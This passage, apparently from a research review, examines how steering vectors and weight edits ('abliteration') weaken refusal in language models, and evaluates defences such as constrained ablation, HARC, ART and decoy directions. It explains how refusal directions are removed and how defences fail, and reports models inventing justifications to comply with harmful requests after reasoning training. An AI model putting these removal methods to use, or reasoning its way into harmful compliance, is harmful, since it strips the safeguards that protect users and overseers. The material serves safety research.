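For sycophancy, they asked the model the same questions twice, once with an instruction to be sycophantic and once with an instruction not to be, and measured how much its preference for a sycophantic answer changed. They then replaced parts of the activations from the sycophantic run with the matching parts from the other run.

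| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the change in preference removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy coordinate only | 29.7% |
| Everything except that coordinate | 48.5% |
| Whole activation | 80.8% |

The sycophancy direction therefore accounted for less than a third of the ordinary difference. Steering along it still lowered the average sycophancy rating from 80 to 39 out of 100. If a sycophancy vector overlaps with refusal, adding it may weaken refusal. But a model that is already sycophantic will not necessarily refuse less, since most of its sycophancy may not lie along that vector.

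The 94% and 30% figures come from tests too different to show that refusal is simpler than sycophancy. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu chose which refusal connections to disrupt by how much they contributed to the refusal coordinate, so restoring that coordinate was likely to repair most of the damage. A fairer comparison would swap the refusal coordinate between harmful and harmless prompts and measure how much of the difference in refusal moved with it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu do not claim that ordinary refusal has only one dimension. The sycophancy result is also limited because it comes from one model instructed to be sycophantic and is based on the probability of prepared answers, not on what the model freely writes.

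### What a cosine can and cannot show

A cosine similarity clearly different from zero shows that adding one vector directly moves activations along the other at the layer where the researchers measured it. It doesn't show how far they move, how the change affects later layers, or whether the model ordinarily uses either direction.

The choice of layer alone can reverse the conclusion. Vennemeyer and colleagues would have found one kind of agreement if they had looked only at layer 5, and two if they had looked only at layer 25. Token position also matters. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a 2026 study of several model families, reports a cosine similarity of only 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS. But it took the harmfulness direction from the user's instruction and the refusal direction from a later token, so token position may explain some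 of the difference.

Directions can look more alike than they are when the prompts used to extract them overlap. *VIAS* (2026) extracted directions for 21 values that an organisation might want a model to follow, and the average cosine similarity between them was 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. *VIAS* attributes this to overlap between the example pairs for different values, which made each direction mostly capture a general difference between complying with values and violating them. Vectors for helpfulness, obedience and politeness are likely to have the same problem if they are built from similar examples.

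Different prompts can also produce different directions for the same behaviour, so a cosine with "the refusal direction" depends on which refusals the researchers collected. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, refusal directions from random samples of the same data had an average cosine of 0.96 with the direction from the full data. But a direction from refused harmful requests and one from refused harmless requests had a cosine of only about 0.1 in one comparison and 0.39 in another. Developers might therefore be able to reduce false refusals with a vector that leaves most refusals of harmful requests intact.

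A low cosine doesn't prove that two vectors do different things, either. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) extracted harm directions in two ways. The directions were about 73 to 75 degrees apart, a cosine below 0.3, yet both separated harmful from harmless prompts with scores of at least 0.91. The same can happen in steering. In *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), vectors for a sceptic and a judge made a Qwen model less sycophantic without causing errors on 16 factual test claims. Aamir and Bin Adil describe such persona vectors as largely independent of the sycophancy direction, even though the vectors achieved 68% to 98% of the effect of one built to reduce sycophancy.

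Conversely, the jailbreak vectors show that a high cosine can come mainly from parts of the vectors that have little to do with safety. Removing their harmfulness component hardly changed how similar they were to each other, but in most models it made them clearly worse at stopping attacks. Only steering with the vectors, or with parts of them, can show which parts matter.

### Helpfulness and refusal

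None of these studies directly measures the overlap between a helpfulness direction and a refusal direction. The closest result is from Zhong and Li, who found that the assistant axis had a cosine of −0.118 with refusal in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen. Both values are small, though larger in magnitude than would typically occur by chance. The axis does not measure helpfulness alone, because the usual assistant character declines harmful requests as well as helping with harmless ones.

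The compliance vector built by Xiong and colleagues is a reversed refusal direction, so it can't settle the question. The sycophancy vector used by Li and colleagues has a negative cosine similarity with the refusal direction, but it represents agreeing with a user, which can make an answer less helpful.

A direct measurement would need examples in which helpfulness varies and refusal doesn't. Researchers could contrast thorough answers to harmless questions with lazy or incomplete ones, leaving out any reply that declines or apologises. They could compare this helpfulness direction with refusal directions from several sets of prompts, at the same layers and token positions, and repeat the comparison in several models. Adding the helpfulness direction while the model responds to harmful requests would show whether any overlap makes it more likely to comply. If the attack success rate stayed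 the same while answers to harmless questions improved, developers would have good reason to think they can make a model more helpful without making it less safe.

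## Attempts to keep the benefit and remove the safety cost

A vector that weakens refusal may also contain a useful part that leaves refusal intact. If developers could isolate that part, they could reduce false refusals or improve formatting without making the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Some researchers have tried to isolate it by building the vector from better examples or by removing part of the finished vector. Others have retrained the model so that its refusals are harder to weaken.

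### Refusal on ordinary tests and under attack

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tried to reduce false refusals in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters while preserving refusal of harmful requests. They tested whether the steered models still refused harmful requests like those used to build the vector ("control specificity") and whether they also refused them in an unfamiliar form, such as inside a jailbreak ("robust specificity"). A model can easily have only control specificity, as the steered model did in the worked threshold example. Goyal and Daumé reviewed 12 earlier steering papers and found that two had checked for side effects on closely related behaviour, and none had done so under attack.

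The comparison covered five methods. Four of them build a vector from wanted examples (answers to harmless and borderline requests, and refusals of harmful ones) and unwanted examples (refusals of borderline requests). The simplest of the four is difference-in-means. Another trains a linear probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two groups apart and uses its weights as the vector. Supervised steering adjusts the vector to make the wanted replies more likely, and a hybrid method combines this with a probe. The fifth method, partial orthogonalisation, takes a direction for false refusal, subtracts the part that lies along the ordinary refusal direction, and removes what is left from the model's activations.

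Goyal and Daumé also tuned the steering so the model would answer as many borderline requests and as few harmful ones as possible. They then tested the model on harmful requests, both directly and inside 25 jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,500 attacks. Their safety score is 1 minus a classifier's harm score.

| Safety, direct / jailbroken | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
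| Score without steering | 0.97 / 0.55 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.60 |
| Change, difference-in-means | −0.04 / −0.28 | −0.02 / −0.16 | −0.08 / −0.15 | +0.04 / −0.16 |
| Change, linear probe | −0.10 / −0.30 | −0.03 / −0.14 | −0.08 / −0.08 | +0.04 / −0.12 |
| Change, supervised steering | +0.01 / −0.19 | +0.05 / −0.05 | −0.03 / −0.09 | +0.04 / −0.16 |
| Change, hybrid | −0.03 / −0.23 | −0.03 / −0.18 | −0.07 / −0.11 | +0.04 / −0.15 |
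| Change, partial orthogonalisation | −0.03 / −0.25 | +0.05 / −0.12 | +0.01 / −0.09 | +0.04 / −0.10 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 cases. The largest drop was on Llama 8B, from 0.55 to 0.25, which the paper's text reports as 55% because it gives changes relative to the starting score. On direct requests, safety fell significantly in only four cases, by 0.07 to 0.10, so a developer who tested only direct requests would usually have seen no problem.

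Most of the methods reduced false refusals. The two larger models answered 4 to 10 percentage points more of the borderline requests from the same source as the examples, and the two smaller ones answered 9 to 32 points more. Goyal and Daumé observe that the largest benefits often came with the largest losses of robustness. The pattern is not consistent, though, since Llama 3B gained the most on these requests and lost at most 0.15 under jailbreaks.

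Including refusals of harmful requests among the wanted examples seems to have achieved little. Goyal and Daumé tested the four methods that use such examples with and without the refusals. Safety under jailbreaks fell by an average of 0.16 with the refusals and 0.19 without them. Nearly all of that difference comes from supervised steering, and the average drop for the other three methods was 0.17 either way. But supervised steering lost much of its benefit when the examples included refusals. It no longer reduced false refusals in the two larger models on a second set of borderline requests, and Qwen's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell by 29 points.

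One likely reason is that the harmful requests in the examples were all stated directly, without jailbreaks. When Goyal and Daumé plotted the models' activations, harmful requests inside jailbreaks lay close to harmless requests, so changing the activations to make a model answer harmless requests will probably also push it toward answering jailbroken ones. The plots show only two dimensions of the activations, so they are weak evidence for this explanation. Developers could add jailbreaks to the examples, but Goyal and Daumé warn that this might not protect against new attacks.

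### A vector built with safety examples

Xiong and colleagues got better results from a similar idea, but in a much smaller test. They built a "safety-aware" vector from 50 harmless instructions paired with compliant replies and 50 harmful instructions paired with refusals, and tried it on Llama-3-8B. The attack success rate on direct requests was 5% with this vector, 4% without steering, and 36% with their original compliance vector. Under jailbreak search, the rates were 76%, 73%, and 93%, respectively.

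This model had almost no false refusals to remove. It refused 2 of 100 harmless prompts without steering and 1 with the safety-aware vector. A vector that did almost nothing would have produced similar numbers, so the experiment can't show that the method keeps the benefit of compliance steering. Gemma-7B would have been a better test because it refused 18% of the harmless prompts before steering.

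### Learning which component to remove

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci described a method that starts from a finished steering vector. Their method, constrained ablation, looks for a direction r of length 1 and removes the vector's component along it:

cleaned vector = v − (r·v)r, rescaled to the length of v

Removing the standard refusal direction uses the same formula with a fixed r. Constrained ablation learns r by solving an optimisation problem:

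minimise L_safety(r), subject to L_effect(r) ≤ ε_e and L_refusal(r) ≤ ε_f

The search looks for the r that best restores refusal of harmful requests without losing too much of the vector's intended effect or causing new false refusals.

L_safety is computed over the first four tokens of the model's replies to harmful requests. Some of these requests are placed inside one of three jailbreak templates. Let p be the unsteered model's probability for a refusal word such as "cannot", and q the probability when the model is steered with the cleaned vector. Each refusal word adds p × log(p/q) to the loss. If steering lowers the probability of "cannot" from 0.8 to 0.4, the word adds 0.55. If steering raises it to 0.9, the word adds −0.09, so minimizing the loss also favors vectors that make the model refuse more than it does without steering.

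L_effect measures how much the cleaned vector changes the model's word choices from those under the original vector, on prompts about the target behaviour. L_refusal measures any increase in refusal words on borderline harmless prompts, compared with the unsteered model. Li and Kasneci set its limit, ε_f, to zero. They combine everything into one quantity:

L_safety + λ_e(L_effect − ε_e) + λ_f(L_refusal − ε_f)

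The weights λ_e and λ_f can't go below zero. Each rises while the search is over the corresponding limit and falls while it is below it. Both limits were necessary. Without them, a corrigibility vector on Llama 3.1 8B became very safe, but false refusals of borderline prompts rose by 50 percentage points.

On Qwen2.5-14B, constrained ablation lowered average attack success from 26.8% to 7.5%, below the unsteered model's 9.0%. Removing the standard refusal direction left it at 18.8%. These averages cover direct requests, the three templates, and three automated attacks that Li and Kasneci did not use when searching for r. One optimises a string of characters to add to the request, another searches for natural-looking jailbreak prompts, and the third uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly.

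| Change in attack success from the unsteered model, in points | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added string, original vector | +5.6 | +16.9 | +12.4 |
| Added string, cleaned vector | −10.5 | +0.7 | +1.9 |
| Prompt search, original vector | +16.2 | +36.7 | +14.3 |
| Prompt search, cleaned vector | −19.2 | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Rewriting, original vector | +5.5 | +8.0 | +8.2 |
| Rewriting, cleaned vector | +1.4 | +2.1 | +1.5 |

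The protection therefore carried over to unfamiliar attacks, where the methods tested by Goyal and Daumé failed. Li and Kasneci report that cleaned vectors never raised attack success by more than 5 points, but this holds only for averages over the three traits they tested. At its highest strength, the cleaned corrigibility vector still raised attack success against Llama by 12.5 points under one template, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

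The cleaned vectors kept most of their intended effect. A language-model judge rated it at an average of 105% of the original on Qwen 7B and 113% on Llama. On Qwen 14B, the vectors kept only about 75% when steering toward the traits, which is also the setting of the 7.5% result. The weaker effect doesn't explain the improvement in safety, because even at half strength the original vectors raised Qwen 14B's attack success by about 8 points on average.

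### What the removal shows about the vector

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a steering vector are largely separable, and that removing a single direction is enough to separate them. Their results support this as a practical claim, but are weaker evidence that the original harm came from a single direction, because removing a learned direction can change a vector more than one might expect.

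Suppose v is (4, 0), where the second number represents a push toward compliance with harmful requests, so v has no such push. Removing its component along r = (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.56, −1.92), and rescaling to the original length gives (3.2, −2.4), which pushes against harmful compliance. In general, some choice of r can turn v to any direction less than 90 degrees away, so constrained ablation is a search over all vectors of the same length as v in those directions.

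This may explain why average attack success on Qwen 7B ended at 15.7%, well below the unsteered model's 24.5%. Li and Kasneci also found no consistent gain from removing two, four or eight directions instead of one, which they take as evidence that the harmful component has few dimensions. The same point offers a simpler explanation, since removing more directions can't turn the vector anywhere that removing one could not. The angle between each original vector and its cleaned version would show how much the search had changed it.

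The search also has to be repeated for each vector. The directions it found for different traits had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84. When Li and Kasneci averaged three of these directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector on Qwen 7B, steering with that vector raised attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing the direction found specifically for that vector brought attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered level.

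### Whether an instruction-following vector can be cleaned

None of the three traits in the main experiments (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) is meant to make a model follow instructions, so the results don't show that developers can remove the safety cost of an instruction-following vector.

The closest test used a conciseness vector on Qwen 7B. The original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points, while the cleaned one lowered it by 12.3 points and kept replies just as short. This is encouraging for vectors that control formatting, but the test covered only one format on one model. Conciseness may also be an easy case, because a model can refuse and still be concise.

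A vector meant to reduce false refusals is probably harder to clean, because its benefit is itself a reduction in refusals. Li and Kasneci's results for Llama 3.1 8B hint at this. The three original trait vectors happened to reduce false refusals of safe *XSTest* prompts by about 4.1 percentage points on average. After cleaning, the reduction was only 0.6 points, so cleaning removed most of the useful compliance along with the harmful compliance.

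That doesn't prove that the two are inseparable. Nothing in the search favoured keeping the reduction, because L_refusal penalises only an increase over the unsteered model. A fairer test would start from a compliance vector and try to preserve its reduction in false refusals. If the search then restored safety under unfamiliar attacks and the model still answered more borderline requests, that would be much stronger evidence that the two can be separated.

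### Taking a steering vector apart

If a steering vector is a mixture, developers might be able to inspect its components and remove the unwanted ones. Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues offer some support for this in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (September 2026). They trained a small sparse autoencoder on the differences between pairs of activations, which are averaged to make a difference-in-means vector. This gave them a set of component directions. They then steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with each component and had a language model describe what had changed.

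A vector built from biomedical text, for example, yielded components for cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. The components usually had more consistent effects than the whole vector. In one Qwen experiment, descriptions of the whole vector's effects on different prompts had an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.33 for descriptions of a component's effects. Part of that advantage arises because Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only the components that passed a filter.

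They also found components related to refusal inside a vector that represented unsafe replies. Removing one of these components raised the model's score for harmful answers (on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.06 to 0.35 in the most affected of four settings, but barely changed it in the least affected. At least some vectors therefore contain parts that work against each other, and removing one part can greatly change the vector's effect on safety.

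The experiment removed parts that supported refusal, the opposite of what a developer would want. Hiramatsu and colleagues suggest that the same technique could exclude harmful parts, but they did not test this. The components of the decomposition also vary with the training data, the number of components and the starting point of training. A simpler mathematical method gave components that were about as consistent but had different meanings. So a developer who finds no component labelled "compliance with harmful requests" can't conclude that the vector is safe, because another decomposition might reveal one.

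### Training a model to connect harm with refusal

Chua and colleagues leave steering vectors alone and retrain the model. Because jailbreaks can suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal, their July 2026 method, HARC (harmfulness-and-refusal coupling), trains the model to activate both whenever a request is harmful. For harmful requests, the training includes this penalty:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refusal)

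Here p_harm and p_refusal are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions. The penalty is zero only when both are at least m. On harmless requests, the training instead penalises any positive similarity. Chua and colleagues apply similar penalties while the model writes its reply, because signs of harm often return at that stage. They also train the model on refusals of harmful requests and keep its word choices on harmless requests close to the original model's.

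The reported harm score is a judge's average rating from 0 to 1, not the share of attacks that succeeded. After retraining, the score across four types of jailbreak fell from 0.43 to 0.09 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 on Qwen2.5-7B. False refusals of safe *XSTest* prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen, with little change in overall ability. This is good evidence that retraining can increase useful compliance and reduce harmful compliance at the same time.

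Coupling seems to account for a good part of the gain. When Chua and colleagues trained Llama without the coupling penalties, it refused 6.5% of the safe prompts, and its average harm score on three of the jailbreaks was 0.23, compared with 0.12 for the full method.

The method has two weaknesses. Requests disguised as code barely activate either signal, so the training has little to strengthen. Llama's harm score on these requests fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. On larger models, safety gains came with more false refusals. Qwen2.5-72B's harm score fell from 0.52 to 0.15, but its refusal rate on a second test of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

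It is also unclear how a coupled model would respond to a compliance vector. The training brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the late layers. According to the score formula, a vector that opposes one of them there would tend to oppose the other too. Coupling could therefore make a model more resistant to jailbreaks but more vulnerable to some steering vectors. Researchers could test this by adding the same compliance vector to a model before and after the training.

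### Why these methods do not bind someone with the weights

All of these protections depend on the developer keeping control of the running model. Xiong and colleagues assume that an attacker can't see or change the steering, and Chua and colleagues designed HARC to defend against attackers who can only send prompts. Those assumptions are reasonable for a hosted service, but they fail once a developer releases the weights.

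A cleaned vector is a separate list of numbers that the developer adds while the model runs, so anyone with the weights can leave it out or use the original vector instead. Even a perfectly cleaned vector would only restore refusal to the unsteered model's level, and anyone with the weights can already suppress that refusal directly. Hiramatsu and colleagues similarly point out that anyone with the access needed to misuse their technique has more direct ways to remove safety behaviour.

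HARC changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads the model also gets the protection. But Chua and colleagues found that further training on about 160 harmful examples was enough to break it. They attribute this to HARC altering only a small part of the model's activations, which helps preserve the model's other abilities but makes the protection easier to undo than a broader change would be. Other researchers train models so that refusal survives changes to the weights.

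These methods can still help when a company steers an open-weight model and hosts it for others. If the company uses a cleaned vector instead of the original, its customers should find the model harder to jailbreak.

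## Safety lost through changes to the weights

Unlike steering, a weight edit can make a change along a direction permanent. People can remove refusal from an open-weight model at low cost by editing its weights using the direction that Arditi and colleagues found, a method practitioners call abliteration. Ordinary training can also weaken refusal, even when nobody intends it to.

### Whether newer models resist editing better

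The developer of one editing method claims that direction-based edits work well on older models but increasingly fail on newer ones. If so, safety training may have become harder to undo. In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) tested the claim on five pairs of models, each pairing an older and a newer release from the same developer. Young edited every model in several ways, then sent it 972 harmful requests that were not used in the editing. WildGuard, an automatic judge, counted the refusals.

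Most of the edits removed one or more estimated refusal directions. The others changed the weights through optimisation, without using an estimated direction. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points.

| Older and newer model | Before editing | After direction-based edits (average) | After the optimisation-based edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | +0.8 | +36.9 | −2.5 |
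| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | +1.0 | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | +17.9 | −1.2 | −0.7 |

Newer releases kept between 1 point less and 37 points more refusal than their predecessors after direction-based edits, and between 26 points less and 34 points more after optimisation-based edits. If newer releases were uniformly more robust, refusal would have increased in every pair, whichever edit Young used. The developer's claim fits the OLMo pair well, but the larger Qwen pair shows nearly the opposite pattern.

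A model that refuses more often is not necessarily harder to edit. Before editing, the newer Mistral model refused 18 percentage points more of the requests than its predecessor. Afterwards, the two refused at about the same rate.

How much safety a model loses can also depend on the edit. Gemma-4-31B refused 89.3% of the requests before editing and 90.1% after one direction-based edit, but only 0.6% after the optimisation-based edit. An auditor who tried only the first edit would have wrongly concluded that the model's refusals were robust to changes to its weights.

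Young ran each edit only once on the four larger pairs. On the small Qwen pair, a second run changed refusal rates by a median of 9.4 points and a maximum of 25.2, and it did not reproduce the 14-point increase seen after the optimisation-based edit. If the larger models vary as much between runs, two of them must differ by about 26 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Only 5 of the 16 comparisons in the larger pairs showed a difference that large. Young also tried a different assumption about the variation, and the OLMo increase after direction-based edits was the only result in the table that was unlikely to be due to chance under both assumptions.

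The results also depended on the choice of requests. Young compiled 200 of them, all asking for malicious code, and took the other 772 from public test sets. After direction-based edits, the newer Gemma's refusal rate was 49 points higher than the older one's on the code requests but 7 points lower on the public ones.

No human checked the judge's labels. The OLMo increase was 32 points with a second automatic judge, instead of 37. This is reassuring, but two judges can share the same errors. The developer of the OLMo models also made WildGuard, and trained the models partly on prompts from WildGuard's training data.

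Other edits can lower the refusal rates further. Young selected edits that changed the models' other behaviour very little, and some edited versions that were already publicly available refused far less. Refusal rates are also an imperfect measure of harm, because a second classifier judged only about 75% of the larger models' non-refusals to be harmful.

The newer OLMo model may have resisted direction-based edits because of how its developer trained it. Young cites a study of a much smaller OLMo model in which more varied refusal openings spread refusal over more directions and made single-direction edits less effective. Young did not measure this effect in the larger models, and the two releases differ in other ways that could also explain the newer model's resistance.

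### Defences against edits and fine-tuning

Some researchers train models to keep refusing after their weights are edited. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on long refusals that explain why the model won't help. An edit then lowered their refusal rates by at most 10%, compared with 70% to 80% for models without the extra training. This fits the opening-token argument, since a model that has learned to refuse throughout a reply depends less on its first few words.

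Another approach suppresses the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. Young cites one such method that lowered attack success on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and a related method that cut attack success by about 95%.

Developers can also try to hide a model's refusal direction. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) add decoy directions to a finished model so that anyone estimating the refusal direction finds the wrong one. According to Young, this lowered the success of one edit on Llama-3-8B from 88.7% to 18%. The decoys have to be chosen carefully, because random ones left attack success at 72.3%, not far below the undefended model's 85.1%. Muhamed and colleagues also tested three other defences, which all failed when the attacker re-estimated the direction on the defended model, with attack success between 68% and 92%.

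A defence that hides the refusal direction may do little against an edit that doesn't depend on finding that direction. Young therefore recommends also testing such defences against optimisation-based edits.

A similar gap affects defences against fine-tuning, the older way to remove refusal. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, studied two of these in detail. One, called TAR, simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and rewards the model for refusing afterwards. The other, SEAM, tries to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model. Its training minimises

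cosine similarity of (gradient on harmful answers) and (gradient on harmless answers)

Here, a gradient describes how to change the weights to make a set of answers more likely. If the gradients for harmful and harmless answers point in opposite directions, each step that makes harmful answers more likely makes harmless ones less likely. But a direction-based edit doesn't follow the gradient for harmful answers, so it can remove refusal without making harmless answers less likely in this way.

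Llama-3.1-8B with the SEAM defence gave harmful answers to at most 2% of direct requests on each of three test sets. After direction-based edits, attack success rose to 73%, 96% and 93%. These figures overstate the effect of a single edit, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as a success if any of 96 edited versions answered it. This also gave the automatic judge 96 chances to wrongly label an answer harmful. With one version chosen in advance, the rates were 58%, 84% and 8%, so the defence still failed badly on two of the three test sets.

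Kuo and colleagues then built their own defence, ART, which edits the model repeatedly during training and teaches it to stay safe despite the edits. They compared ART with the other defences on one of the test sets.

| Attack success on Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful fine-tuning | Direction-based edits |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.6% | 99.0% |
| SEAM | 73.4% | 98.0% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83.0% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65.0% |
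| TAR and ART together | 43.0% | 67.0% |

ART helped against edits but not against fine-tuning. TAR helped most against fine-tuning, and combining ART and TAR gave some protection against both edits and fine-tuning. But the best result against edits was 65%, which would not stop an attacker who can try several versions.

It is hard to tell how well TAR works against edits, because Kuo and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 83% in one experiment and 26% in another, on the same model and test set. TAR also lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test from 68.0% to 47.4%. ART seems to have smaller side effects, but it raised false refusals from 0% to 11% in a small Gemma model.

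These results do not show that lasting protection is impossible. The defences against edits were mostly tested on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and some worked well against the attack their developers had in mind, although an attacker with the weights can choose a different one.

### Willingness and ability

Young also describes a defence in which an edit can still remove refusal, but the model is trained to answer most hazardous requests with false information. This could work because an attacker needs a correct answer, and a model that no longer refuses may still be unable to give one.

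In *Ablating Safety*, David and Gervais (2026) measured willingness and ability separately in three Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. They gave each model 30 authorised security tasks, such as repairing vulnerable code, and 10 harmful requests outside that scope. Removing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the average score on the security tasks rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. They removed the direction while the models ran, without changing the weights, but a permanent edit with the same effect should cause the same problem.

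The small gain in the security score is about what we would see if the models refused fewer tasks but became no more capable. They originally refused 17% of the security tasks. If a refusal scored zero, their average on the tasks they attempted was 0.46 / 0.83, or about 0.55. After the intervention they refused 11%, so with unchanged ability they should have scored 0.89 × 0.55, or about 0.49.

The two scores are still difficult to compare because the security tasks were defensive and the unsafe score came from other requests. The unsafe score counted any reply that didn't refuse and contained procedural language, so it doesn't measure whether the harmful answers would have worked. The sample was also small. Across 10 requests to each of three models, unsafe compliance rose from 3 of 30 replies to 14.

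Training improved the models' ability much more than removing refusal did. When David and Gervais fine-tuned the models on 240 examples of authorised security work, the security score reached 0.87 and unsafe compliance was only 0.13. Removing refusal is therefore a poor way to make a small model useful for security work.

A more capable model can do more once it stops refusing. *Willing but Unable* (Carleo, Liguori and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking three sizes of a Qwen coding model to insert a common security flaw into safe programs, to create training data for software that detects such flaws. The researchers used 20 longer web applications and 50 short pieces of code, and made each request three times before and after a weight edit.

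| Longer applications / short pieces of code | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused before the edit | 0% / 7% | 73% / 5% | 100% / 100% |
| Inserted the flaw before the edit | 32% / 50% | 22% / 94% | 0% / 0% |
| Inserted the flaw after the edit | 25% / 48% | 90% / 89% | 88% / 97% |

After the edit, the refusal rate was at or near zero in every model. The smallest model got no better at the task, because its earlier failures had not come from refusing. It often copied the safe code unchanged or modified the wrong part. The largest model went from never inserting the flaw to almost always inserting it.

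The rate of successful harmful answers depends on both factors:

success rate = share of requests attempted × share of attempts that succeed

On the longer applications, the 7-billion-parameter model originally attempted 27% of the requests and succeeded on about 81% of those attempts, which gives the 22% in the table. After the edit, it attempted all of the requests and succeeded on 90% of them, so its ability changed little, if at all.

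Removing refusal adds little risk on a harmful task that a model can't carry out, but refusal may be the main thing preventing a more capable model from helping. An experiment on small models can therefore make removing refusal look less dangerous than it would be in a more capable model. The coding results can't show how steeply this risk grows, because the two larger models were already close to the maximum on an easy task. The results also cover only one family of models and one kind of flaw.

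Weight edits usually leave most of a model's ability intact. Across Young's 42 main edited models, the average score on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Souly and colleagues found that many jailbreaks, by contrast, tend to make models less capable. Because edited models keep most of their ability, removing refusals becomes more useful to an attacker as the underlying models improve, even if the editing methods stay the same.

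### Safety lost by accident

A developer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data may weaken its refusal without noticing. For example, in *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested open-weight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters before and after reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding. On 313 harmful requests, attack success rates were below 5% before the training and 60% to 95% after it. The threshold for success was the same for both versions but fairly low, a harm rating of 2 on a scale from 1 to 5.

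Some models generated justifications for harmful requests and then complied. When asked for a strategy to steal credit card data from a shop, one model generated the justification that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. Such justifications appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful attacks.

The models could still identify harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

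To see what had changed, Yong and Bach built a compliance direction from *XSTest* questions, some of them harmless, by contrasting helpful replies with refusals and using system prompts to produce each kind. They then measured how far one model's activations on harmful requests extended along this direction. Training on mathematics and other reasoning problems changed these activations from pointing strongly away from compliance to pointing strongly toward it.

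That measurement alone can't show that the shift caused the harmful answers. The causal evidence is better for a second change, in which the model's justifications for complying led it to represent a request as less harmful. When Yong and Bach steered the model back toward representing the request as harmful just after such a justification, it began to refuse again.

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have a similar effect. In *DataShield*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on a standard set of harmless instructions and answers. The model's activations on harmful requests moved much further toward compliance, while its representation of harm barely changed. Harmful and harmless requests still formed clearly separate groups in their plots after training. This is stronger evidence than the plots in which Xiong and colleagues saw the groups mix, because Zhang and colleagues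 used a linear projection, and groups that a line can separate in such a projection must also be separable in the full activation space.

Zhang and colleagues use this shift to filter training data before fine-tuning. They compute a compliance direction by taking the mean activation for harmful answers and subtracting the mean for refusals of the same requests. They choose a layer where a large share of the variation along this direction is between the two groups rather than within them, which makes compliance and refusal easy to tell apart. They then score each training example by how far it shifts activations toward compliance and leave out the highest-scoring examples.

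Training on low-scoring examples reportedly preserves safety much better than training on high-scoring ones. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers. A filter for harmful content would miss them because they contain nothing harmful.

The filter supports the idea that learning to comply with harmless requests can carry over to harmful ones, but it does not prove that the compliance direction is the cause. Long, open-ended answers might score highly but weaken refusal for another reason. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring examples of the same length and type would help test this.

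Training with a much narrower purpose can also accidentally reduce safety. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to detect when someone had added a steering vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. After this training, one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, complied with 23 of 100 harmful requests without any steering, up from 1.

Something other than the detection task may have caused the 22-point rise. Half of the training data came from Alpaca, a dataset of ordinary instructions that Fonseca Rivera and Africa included to preserve the model's general abilities. Zhang and colleagues used the same dataset to show how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety. Training a second model on the Alpaca examples alone would show how much of the rise they account for.

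The trained model was also easier to steer into harmful compliance. With a vector built for that purpose, it complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model did at every strength tested. Only part of that gap existed without steering. A compliance vector that looks acceptable on a developer's original model could therefore be more dangerous on a fine-tuned version.

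A small amount of safety data may prevent much of the loss. Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safe reasoning to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning ability. This would help a company that wants to keep a model safe while fine-tuning it for its own product, but it would not stop someone who leaves the examples out.

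### Making a harmless direction permanent

None of these studies writes a harmless instruction-following direction into a model's weights and then tests whether the model still refuses harmful requests. Their weight edits deliberately target refusal, and the accidental safety losses come from training, which changes many things at once.

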